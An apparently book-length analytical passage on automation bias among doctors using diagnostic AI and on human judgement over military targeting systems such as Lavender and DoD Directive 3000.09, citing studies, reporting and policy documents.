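Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice when one's own information should have led to a different decision. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of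 mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

The researchers had invented the product, and a real one might make fewer mistakes, and might not make them after a run of correct advice. Even so, the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong, although they had the image in front of them and knew how to read it.

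Teaching doctors about AI doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did. One group received suggestions without errors. The other received suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted, and scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

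A doctor who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement is not always deference. To account for this, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had thirteen Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it produced diagnoses but didn't show them. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8 percent of the time if they couldn't.

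By this estimate, only about 17 of the 56 percentage points come from seeing the suggestion, and that difference was not statistically significant. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctors' final list of up to three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3 percent without it to 74.6 percent with it. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the unaided doctors were not allowed to look anything up. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the assistant.

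Advice that misleads doctors when it is wrong can still improve their decisions overall. Suppose a doctor is right 75 percent of the time alone, 85 percent with correct advice and 45 percent with wrong advice. If the system is wrong in a share e of cases, her overall accuracy is 85 − 40e percent, so the advice helps if it is wrong less than a quarter of the time. Hanhart and Zohar cite a real gain of this kind from a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women. AI support for reading mammograms raised the share of cancers detected from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, with no loss in how reliably the screening cleared healthy women.

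A hospital that looks only at the total might reasonably accept this trade. But Hanhart and Zohar point out that a program's mistakes tend to fall on whole groups of patients, in every hospital that runs it. If the quarter of cases it gets wrong are mostly, for example, patients with darker skin or an unusual form of the disease, those patients would be better off with a doctor who had not seen its advice.

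### Whether explanations help

Explanations of a model's predictions did not help clinicians tell good advice from bad in a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised by Hanhart and Zohar. Clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written case descriptions. Predictions from a standard model improved their accuracy, but predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points from their own baseline. The researchers also added images showing which features the biased model relied on. The features were visibly unrelated to the illness, but the images restored none of the lost accuracy.

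Two-thirds of the participants did not know that a model could be biased in this way. That may be why the explanations failed, since users would see a highlighted patch of an X-ray as a warning only if they suspected that the model might be relying on the wrong part of the image. This gives some support to Stader's view that users need to understand a system's assumptions more than its mechanism.

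Language models can produce written explanations, which doctors may find easier to question than a highlighted image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each. One group worked alone. The other groups saw advice from GPT-4, an older language model, as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

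The radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. The other two groups' gains of 5.0 and 2.5 points were not statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch the model's mistakes.

Their own figures give little support to that explanation. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step argument followed it 30 percent of the time. Those who saw little or no explanation followed it 25 to 31 percent of the time, depending on whether the little explanation given was correct. The step-by-step argument seems to have helped more when the model was right, by persuading doctors to accept a correct diagnosis they might otherwise have rejected. The advice was also slightly better, because the model got 16 of the 20 cases right when it gave a step-by-step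 argument and 15 when it didn't. One extra correct case could raise a radiologist's score by up to 5 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the advice's format from that of its quality. The step-by-step format still did best after they adjusted statistically for whether the model was right. But they found no significant effect of that format among cases where the advice was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, perhaps because this restriction removed many of the cases in which the advice made a difference.

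When the advice was wrong, the list of five diagnoses did the most harm. Radiologists followed an incorrect first suggestion between 63 and 80 percent of the time. Doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too soon, but a ready-made list may make them feel they have already considered enough alternatives.

A warning attached to a particular case may work better than an explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. In three of them, its recommendations contained deliberate and serious errors. One group saw a general statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, similar to Wisconsin's COMPAS warnings. This group also saw a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation,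 which the researchers derived from the ratings of three other language models. It scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw the recommendations alone.

Because the doctors received both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. If it was the traffic light, it's still unclear whether the doctors were using their own judgement. The light may have prompted them to think again about the doubtful cases, or they may simply have deferred to three models instead of one. Researchers could test this by showing a green light beside some wrong recommendations and counting how many doctors still objected.

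### What makes checking possible

Doctors check advice more when they have something to check it against. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study in which Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a teaching hospital. In one department, radiologists who disagreed with a tool worked out how its finding related to their own. They were reading chest CT scans, so they could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and look at earlier scans. In the other two departments, radiologists either accepted or dismissed the tool's output without examining it. A single X-ray of a hand, for instance, gave them almost no way to investigate a surprising result.

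All of these radiologists had formal authority over the diagnosis, and most of the difference seems to have come from the material they had to work with. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, similarly reports that people are more likely to defer to an output when it is harder to verify independently. Before buying a system, a hospital that wants its doctors to keep using their own judgement should therefore ask how a doctor who doubts an answer could check it in ten minutes. It also has to give doctors enough time to do this.

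Doctors who dismiss advice without considering it can do harm too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to a language model and left others with conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, which summarises the trial, the 50 doctors had median scores of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Access to the model barely improved the doctors' scores on these written cases, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

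Most of this evidence comes from simulations, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of PreA, a chatbot, in real consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The two groups also showed no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. It doesn't show that they weighed the assessments carefully, because doctors who never read them would have produced the same result.

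Hanhart and Zohar suggest that trainees should record their own reading before they see the system's. They cite a randomised comparison in which doctors were about equally accurate whether a language model gave its assessment before or after their own, so trainees may lose little accuracy by recording theirs first. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite earlier research in which suggestions helped much more when they came before doctors had formed a first hypothesis.

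Even if the suggested order reduces accuracy somewhat, it leaves a record of what the doctor thought before she saw the advice, an advantage that neither paper stresses. A hospital could then count how often she changed a wrong answer to a right one and how often she did the reverse, which would make her judgement much easier to inspect.

### Skill when the software is off

A doctor can overrule a system only if she could have read the scan without it. The best-known evidence that this ability might fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Hanhart and Zohar report on a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at several centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. Before the software was introduced, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found an adenoma in 22.4 percent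 of the colonoscopies they did without it.

Finding adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred is a serious loss if the software caused it. But the study was observational, so the patients might have differed between the two periods. If doctors found adenomas in 40 percent of high-risk patients and 20 percent of low-risk ones, a fall in the share of high-risk patients from 42 to 12 percent would lower the overall rate from 28.4 to 22.4 percent with no change in skill. A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the decline, and so could other changes over time.

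A 2026 trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no such decline. It followed doctors before, during and after a period with detection software, and their unaided performance was no worse after they stopped using it. Hanhart and Zohar try to reconcile the two results. The doctors in the 2025 study were still using the software in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, while those in the 2026 trial had stopped. Doctors might therefore pay less attention while they are used to having help, and recover afterwards. The decline in the 2025 study may also have had some other cause.

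The 2026 trial also found that inexperienced doctors detected more adenomas while the software was running, but were not significantly better than at the start once it was withdrawn. They had apparently learned little from having the growths pointed out to them. A hospital that relied on software to make up for inexperience could end up with senior doctors who had never learned to manage without it. However, the trial's last phase was fairly small, and it was not designed to measure how doctors acquire a skill.

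### When no doctor reads the image

Some systems work without a doctor interpreting the results. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes. It decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist, and no doctor reviews the photograph at the point of care, so calculation has in practice replaced human judgement for that decision.

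In its main trial, IDx-DR detected 87.2 percent of the patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it. The chance that a cleared patient has the disease also depends on how common it is among the clinic's patients. If 20 percent of them have it, about 1 in 29 of those the system clears will have it. If 5 percent have it, about 1 in 136 will. The trial recruited extra patients who were likely to have the disease, so a clinic has to work out the figure for its own patients.

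Hanhart and Zohar object that a clinician who receives only a verdict and a photograph cannot check one against the other. The objection is fair if the clinician remains responsible for the result. It is less persuasive as an argument against using the system at all, because a primary care patient may have no access to an eye specialist. If nobody would otherwise examine her eyes until her sight began to fail, a system that misses about 13 percent of cases is a large improvement.

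The choice of whom to refer is also fairly narrow, and the main harm of a wrong referral is an unnecessary appointment. A system would be harder to defend if it made the choice facing Alice, the cancer patient Muralidharan and colleagues imagine.

Software can also replace a doctor's judgement without anyone authorising it. The care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues audited left enrolment to doctors, but the software prompted them about only the top 45 percent of patients. The threshold usually excluded the other 55 percent unless a doctor thought of the programme unprompted. A regulator examined the evidence before IDx-DR could turn patients away without a doctor's review, but a health system can deny extra help to more than half of its patients simply by choosing whom to put on a list.

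### Experiments on the wards

The care programme would be a good place to test whether reflected use works. A health system could show some doctors only the score, tell a second group that it predicts cost instead of illness, and tell a third group how much sicker Black patients are than white patients with the same score. If only the third group chose sicker patients, telling doctors what the score predicts would not be enough. If none of the groups did, the health system should change the score's target instead of relying on doctors to correct for it. Since a better target is already available, the trial would have to use past cases so that no patient lost a place because of it.

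Researchers could test whether doctors lose their skills by introducing detection software at randomly chosen hospitals and having every doctor work without it on some days. If skills declined only at hospitals using the software, a general change over time could not be the cause. The trial should last for years and include trainees, because the 2026 results suggest that the greater danger may be to doctors who have not yet learned to find the growths themselves.

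## Targeting systems and what counts as a human decision to attack

An intelligence officer who doubts software's identification of a man as a militant may have only phone records and some drone footage to check it against, whereas a doctor who doubts a computer's warning can often order another test. Nobody can undo a strike, either. Armies that use targeting software usually say that a person makes the final decision, but people disagree about whether someone who approves a target the software suggests has judged the case or only accepted the software's answer.

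### Recommending a target and attacking it

Some targeting systems only recommend targets. If a commander approves one, a pilot may attack it with an ordinary bomb. Other systems are weapons that find and attack targets themselves.

The US Department of Defense sets out its rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. An operator who fires a homing missile at a particular column of tanks has selected the target, even though the missile steers itself. A weapon sent over a valley to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the directive does not count a type of tank as a specific target.

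Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and some cases are hard to classify. Under the Pentagon's directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, rank them and show them to an operator, as long as the operator controls which ones to select. Suppose a screen shows one vehicle marked as hostile. The weapon is semi-autonomous if it fires only when the operator presses a button within ten seconds, and autonomous if it fires unless the operator presses the button in that time. The operator might give the vehicle the same amount of thought in both cases.

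Whether a person makes the final decision matters when a targeting program makes a mistake. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine a program that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who has to decide what happens next can watch the video and see that the person has no weapon. If the same program controls a weapon that is out of radio range, nobody can stop the attack.

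### What the laws of war require

The main rules on attacks are distinction, proportionality and precaution. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out in detail. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, but both accept the basic principles.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, but lawyers disagree about what counts as a direct part. The designers of a system that looks for "militants" therefore have to settle a legal question when they define its target variable, such as whether to include a man who only cooks for a militia. The system also needs data that separate fighters from people who resemble them, such as a fighter's brother who phones the same numbers and sleeps in the same house.

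Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Software can help estimate the harm, for instance by counting the phones in a building. Calculating what would be excessive is much harder, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. The advantage also depends on the situation. Destroying a bridge with three civilians on it might be proportionate an hour before an enemy column crosses it, but not a week after the enemy has retreated.

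Someone could turn the proportionality rule into a formula, like the one for treatment thresholds, by choosing an exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage. But while a doctor can ask a patient how much he minds a side effect, the civilians near a military target have no say in the rate, and the attackers who choose it have an interest in giving civilian harm little weight. States have never agreed on a rate, so commanders have to judge each attack, and lawyers who review the decision ask what a reasonable commander would have thought with the same information.

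The principle of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be wrong. The person who approves a target nomination therefore has specific duties. But how much verification is feasible depends partly on how many targets each officer has to check. An army that chooses to produce targets faster than its staff can verify them has itself made careful checking less feasible.

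### Lavender and the Gospel

Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. The article relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets.

By this account, the army designed Lavender to mark all suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. +972 Magazine reported that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, when the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes. Officers did not have to check why the system had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one source said that staff were often no more than a "rubber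 stamp", and reported usually spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

According to Nordot, which relayed the investigation, the sources also said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-level Hamas member and authorised the killing of as many as 100 civilians to reach a commander.

The Conversation describes two related systems, again from +972's reporting. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, "almost automatically" identifies buildings to bomb. The other, called Where's Daddy?, tracks people whom Lavender has marked and alerts the army when they return home, often to their families.

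The Israeli army disputed this account in a statement in April 2024. It denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether somebody was one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack, and that analysts had to check independently that each target met the legal definitions.

Fortune (2024) noted that +972 also shared its sources' accounts with the *Guardian*. This let a second newsroom examine them, but the *Guardian*'s reporting is not independent confirmation, because both outlets relied on the same unnamed officers. The army's statement and the officers' claims may also conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require an independent check in its written procedures while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it.

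If the reported figures are right, most of them came from people:

| Reported figure or practice | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| As many as 37,000 people marked | Computed, using data and a definition of a militant that people chose |
| About 20 seconds for each target | An officer's practice |
| A check that the target was male | An officer's practice |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed for a junior member | The army's choice |
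| As many as 100 civilian deaths allowed for a commander | The army's choice |
| An alert when a marked person came home | Computed, for a purpose that people chose |

Even the figure of 37,000 probably did not come from calculation alone. If Lavender gives people scores, as classifiers usually do, the length of the list depends on the threshold score for inclusion. Someone who wanted more targets could have lowered the threshold without any new information about Gaza.

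The allowances for civilian deaths are the most troubling figures, and they could have been set without a machine. They fix in advance how many civilian deaths are acceptable for a whole class of targets, but the law requires a separate judgement for each attack about whether the expected deaths are excessive compared with the military advantage. Killing a junior member who is about to fire a rocket brings a different advantage from killing one of the same rank who is asleep at home. An allowance could work as a restraint if officers still refused strikes they thought excessive when the expected deaths were below the limit, but if they treated it as permission, nobody weighed the advantage of the particular attack.

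Mistakes in identification increase the number of civilians killed for each militant. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on junior members, 10 of the targets are really civilians, and each strike also kills 15 bystanders. The strikes would kill 90 militants and 1,510 civilians. The allowance is a limit, so the average number of deaths per strike could be much lower. But an officer who assumes that every name on the list is correct will overestimate the military advantage of each attack.

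Software can alert an army when a targeted person arrives home. He is easier to find there, but his family is likely to be there too. Somebody still has to decide, as a matter of precaution, whether to attack then or wait until he leaves.

### What a 20-second check can find

An officer who checks only a target's sex has judged only whether the target is male, and approval on that basis can leave the machine's list almost unchanged. In an invented example, a system marks 1,000 people as targets, of whom 900 are militants, all men, and 100 are civilians, including ten women. The officer removes the ten women and approves everyone else. The list still includes 90 civilians, and the share of mistakes has fallen only from 10 to 9.1 percent.

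More time would help only if the officer could also examine the evidence behind each name, such as the intercepted call or the footage. Radiologists examined surprising results more closely when they could scroll through neighbouring images. But a large army can't convincingly use a shortage of time as an excuse. At 20 seconds each, one officer could go through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days, and thirty officers could spend ten minutes on each name in the same period.

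How sure an officer should be that a target is a fighter depends on how bad it is to kill a civilian by mistake compared with sparing a fighter. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold formula requires 95 percent certainty. A list that is 90 percent accurate falls short of that, so the human check would have to make up the difference. Some people would reject any such ratio because they think the harm of sparing a fighter can't be weighed against an innocent person's life, and they should want an even more thorough check.

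Automation bias, which misled even very experienced radiologists, can make a quick check even weaker. The effect on officers may be smaller, because they work with different material and may have training that radiologists lack. But they are often short of sleep and time, and rarely learn promptly whether a target was the right one. Wood and Rebera add that armies may suffer from action bias, a preference for systems that produce clear and striking results over ones that may be strategically better. An officer with this bias would find it easier to approve a strike than to explain why he had let a suspect go.

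An army could measure the effect of a nomination by giving officers practice files, like those that could test judges, as long as some officers saw the same files without the nomination.

### A requirement without a definition

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that their commanders and operators can use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase appears in both *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and the 2023 revision, which a department official called "a clarification, not a major change".

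The directive requires weapons to undergo realistic tests. They must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for input. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles.

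The Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons defines "target selection" and "failure" in its glossary, but not an appropriate level of judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the earlier text. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't specify what an operator must know about a target. It also doesn't ban any particular weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023).

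There is a good argument for leaving "appropriate" undefined. A rule that required two minutes of thought about each target would make a missile shield useless and could still be far too lax for an attack on a man in a crowded street. IFAB, football's rule-making body, lets referees decide what counts as "persistent" offences for a similar reason. However, referees make these decisions in public, so players learn over a season roughly what the word means. Nobody outside the Pentagon can learn what "appropriate" means in this way, because they never see the decisions.

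The requirement also concerns what a weapon's design allows. A screen could let an operator examine a target for ten minutes while his commander expects an answer in ten seconds. The directive separately tells operators to take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, but this also leaves open how much time an operator must have. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so software that just listed people for pilots to bomb might fall outside it.

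Other governments use different terms, which The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares. A British defence rulebook refers to "appropriate human oversight" and a broader policy to "meaningful human control", while NATO's principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases are not equivalent. An operator who can stop a weapon at any moment has control of it even if he is not paying attention, but he exercises judgement only if he considers whether this attack, on this target, is right.

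NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the Pentagon as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is true only in a loose sense, because the directive provides for weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets with no further human action. The person "in the loop" may have decided to switch on the weapon in a certain area hours before it found anything to attack.

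### New doctrine and a dispute with a developer

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new guidance on how American forces choose targets, but did not publish it. According to a Bloomberg report, which NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The guidance warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

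The chapter describes a possible future rather than current practice, so the official's reply may be accurate. But a person who must approve each attack has to at least do something before it happens, while a person who only monitors has to notice a mistake and intervene in time, which becomes harder as the number of attacks grows.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he was worried a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or reduce the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September without a widely reported new version, although the Pentagon may have revised the directive quietly, as it did with its targeting guidance.

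At the end of September, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and robotic weapons. It is meant to deal with a purchasing system that can't keep up with technological change, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The Pentagon plans for the command to begin operating by October 2027, according to a memo described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The plan is to field cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. Many may carry supplies or only watch, but an operator who has to supervise 50 armed drones can give each one little more than a minute an hour.

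The Pentagon has also fallen out with Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. The Pentagon has used Anthropic's tools on classified networks and in operations in Iran. The company insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. C4ISRNET reported that by the start of October a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company.

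Trump's memorandum requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or to change it substantially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

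The government is reasonably concerned that soldiers could lose a system in the middle of a battle because an executive has changed his mind, and that voters cannot remove the head of a software company as they can a president. But a company that refuses in advance to supply a product for a certain use does not take away a system that soldiers already depend on. If the company objects that the product makes too many mistakes, the government could test that claim and publish at least a summary of the results. Tests would not settle the company's other claim, that people should make the final decision, because that is a value choice.

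UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, describing them as "morally repugnant". States discuss these weapons in a UN group of government experts, and 42 of them made a joint statement to the group in September 2025. The effect of a ban would depend on how it defined the weapons. If it covered only those that attack without human approval, an army could comply by having an officer approve each attack, even if the officer had only 20 seconds to decide.

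### Frightened soldiers and calm machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could one day obey the laws of war better than people do. A soldier at a checkpoint may fire at a family's car because he fears it carries a bomb. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so its makers could program it to wait until the car's occupants showed a weapon. It would not take revenge for a dead friend, and it could report crimes that soldiers might hide.

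Arkin's claim is about how machines could perform, and it does not require them to judge as people do. It applies the argument for using formulas to decisions about killing. Robots are to be compared with actual soldiers, who are sometimes tired, angry or badly trained, so it would be unfair to reject a robot merely because it made some mistakes.

Some of Arkin's critics reply that systematic killing without judgement is wrong in itself, however accurate it is. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns made a similar objection based on dignity. He argued that being killed by a machine reduces a person to an object, because a machine cannot understand what he is losing. On this view, someone should have to consider each human target as a person before killing him, and should be able to refuse.

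Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire for reasons that aren't in any rule. Wood and Rebera mention the "naked soldier", an enemy who may lawfully be shot but is bathing or enjoying the sunshine when a soldier finds him. Some soldiers have held their fire because at that moment they saw a man rather than an enemy. A robot built not to feel fear or anger would presumably not have this response either.

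The critics still have to explain why a human decision to attack matters more than the number of dead. Suppose that in a thousand encounters human patrols would kill ten civilians by mistake and robots would kill four. Insisting on human patrols would mean six more civilian deaths. It is hard to see how those six people benefit from a soldier considering them first, especially if he does so in a panic and for only half a second.

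A better reply is that greater accuracy may not reduce the total number of civilian deaths. If robots are cheap and put no soldiers at risk, an army may use them five times as often. At four mistakes per thousand encounters, they would kill 20 civilians in 5,000 encounters, twice as many as the human patrols killed. Whether this would happen is an empirical question, but the worry is realistic. Abraham found that the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, wrote a book under a pen name in 2021 about combining human and artificial intelligence. According to Progressive Hub, which reprinted the investigation, the commander described people as a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving new targets. Removing that bottleneck increases the number of targets, whether or not each one is better chosen.

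The objection from dignity also depends on what the machine attacks. It is strong for a drone that hunts individual people, but it hardly applies to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

Calculation could also protect civilians without choosing targets. In early 2026 a strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg did not report whether AI had a part in choosing the target. Some targeting experts mentioned in its report hope for automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. Reviewing a false alarm would take a few minutes.

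### Judgement as something that runs out

Wood and Rebera argue that people with trained practical judgement can use a system responsibly even if nobody can trace how it reaches its outputs. They therefore reject the choice between trusting such opaque systems and banning them. Their model is the person of practical wisdom in Aristotle's ethics, who sees what a situation requires without working it out from rules. They believe soldiers can learn this kind of judgement through practice and then apply it to the system itself. An experienced operator would learn how the system tends to behave, much as an animal handler gets to know a dog, and would notice signs that it was nearing its limits.

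This is a demanding version of reflected use. Stader wants users to know the human choices behind an output, while Wood and Rebera want them to know how the system behaves. The capital T that changed Delphi's answer shows why that knowledge is useful. But a dog handler sees within seconds whether the dog has found something, whereas an officer who sends a name for a strike may never learn whether the man was a militant. Without that feedback, he could use a system for years and become more confident without getting better at spotting its errors.

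Wood and Rebera's most original idea is that judgement is a finite resource. Tiredness, stress and a long run of decisions use it up, and rest restores it. An experienced commander uses less of it on a given decision than a novice does. Wood and Rebera conclude that commanders should not use opaque systems by default. A commander should consider one only if she would otherwise run out of judgement before making all the decisions that matter, and only after looking for a simpler system or a subordinate to take some of the work.

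They imagine a commander's capacity for judgement as a meter that runs from 100 to 0. If she faces 30 decisions in a day and each uses 4 points, she needs 120 points, so she will make the last decisions badly. If a system that intercepts incoming drones takes over ten of the 30 decisions, and setting its limits uses 15 points, she needs only 95, so she has enough judgement for the 20 decisions about where to attack and whom to spare.

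Used this way, delegation protects human judgement. But according to the officers in the Lavender investigation, the army delegated the question that most needs judgement, who was a militant, and did not use the time saved to examine the remaining choices more carefully.

The idea of a limited supply is plausible, but Wood and Rebera don't measure it. The fall in parole rulings over a session fits the idea, though nobody has shown that the judges' supply was running out. The proposal also relies on the commander to notice when her judgement is failing, which tired people do badly. Wood and Rebera partly answer this by making superiors responsible for withdrawing a system from an officer who can't be trusted with it, but in a crisis the superior may be just as tired.

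Wood and Rebera's test for unnecessary delegation is less convincing. They hold that a commander who has delegated should end the day with almost no judgement left, because otherwise she delegated too much. But she can't know in the morning how the day will go. If it might use up 80 points of judgement or 120, she is right to prepare for 120, so having some left after a quiet day doesn't show that she delegated too much. A commander who planned to finish near zero would have almost nothing in reserve for a surprise attack at dusk, and would make her last decisions in the state that Wood and Rebera warn against.

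They also argue that human sensitivity to a situation can't be turned into rules, because if it could, engineers would probably have built it into machines. That doesn't follow, since engineers may not have the data yet, and neural networks already pick up patterns that nobody has written down as rules. Their argument about responsibility is stronger. They write that a machine can take over the functions of a role, but the responsibility only moves to other people. An army that adopts a targeting system should therefore be able to name the person who answers for each strike.

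### The records that would settle the dispute

An army could find out whether its officers exercise judgement when they approve the system's nominations. For each nomination, it would need to record the system's output, what the officer looked at and for how long, the decision and the reason, the expected civilian deaths, and what investigators later found. Most usefully, it could then compare how often officers reject wrong nominations and correct ones. If they reject 5 percent of both, their approval adds nothing. If they reject 60 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the correct ones, they are exercising judgement, and the army has good reason to keep them in the process.

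Even complete records would not always show whether a person marked as a militant was one. Investigators may be unable to reach a bombed building, and an army with an interest in the answer may count a dead man as a militant because the system had marked him. Investigators may never learn whether the people officers decided to spare were militants. The army could partly make up for these gaps by running exercises that include deliberately wrong nominations.

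Outsiders rarely see how armies use targeting systems, and the latest American targeting doctrine available to the public dates from 2018. Armies have some good reasons for secrecy, since an enemy who learned which phone habits mark a man as a militant would change them. But secrecy also hides careless work. A person on a target list doesn't know he is on it, so he can't check the information used against him, whereas Loomis could at least check the answers that went into his COMPAS score in court.

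Inspectors with security clearance can find out more. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO surveyed one official from each project. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, which are non-binding guidance. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this may change. The office that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

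The principles also call for real-time monitoring. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once the military began using it. Without monitoring, even an inspector with full clearance may find no records showing whether officers were catching the system's mistakes.

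## Whether language models can do what judging was said to require

Unlike a points table, a language model can take in a case file, set out the arguments on both sides and return a verdict with reasons. This revives the question of replacement in kind, which is whether a system can do what a person does when judging.

The critics of calculation thought judging required several abilities that only people have: handling ambiguous language, questioning how a problem is framed, giving reasons, having something at stake in the answer, and facing a future that past cases don't settle. Researchers can test language models for some of these, for example by checking how a model interprets an ambiguous word. But if having something at stake means having a life that can go well or badly, nothing a model writes could prove that it has such a life.

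Freire, Nahon and colleagues argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that we should separate what a system visibly does from claims about the capacities behind it. People find this hard, as Weizenbaum learned from ELIZA. Freire and colleagues call the tendency to perceive a mind in fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds.

### Medical cases without a doctor

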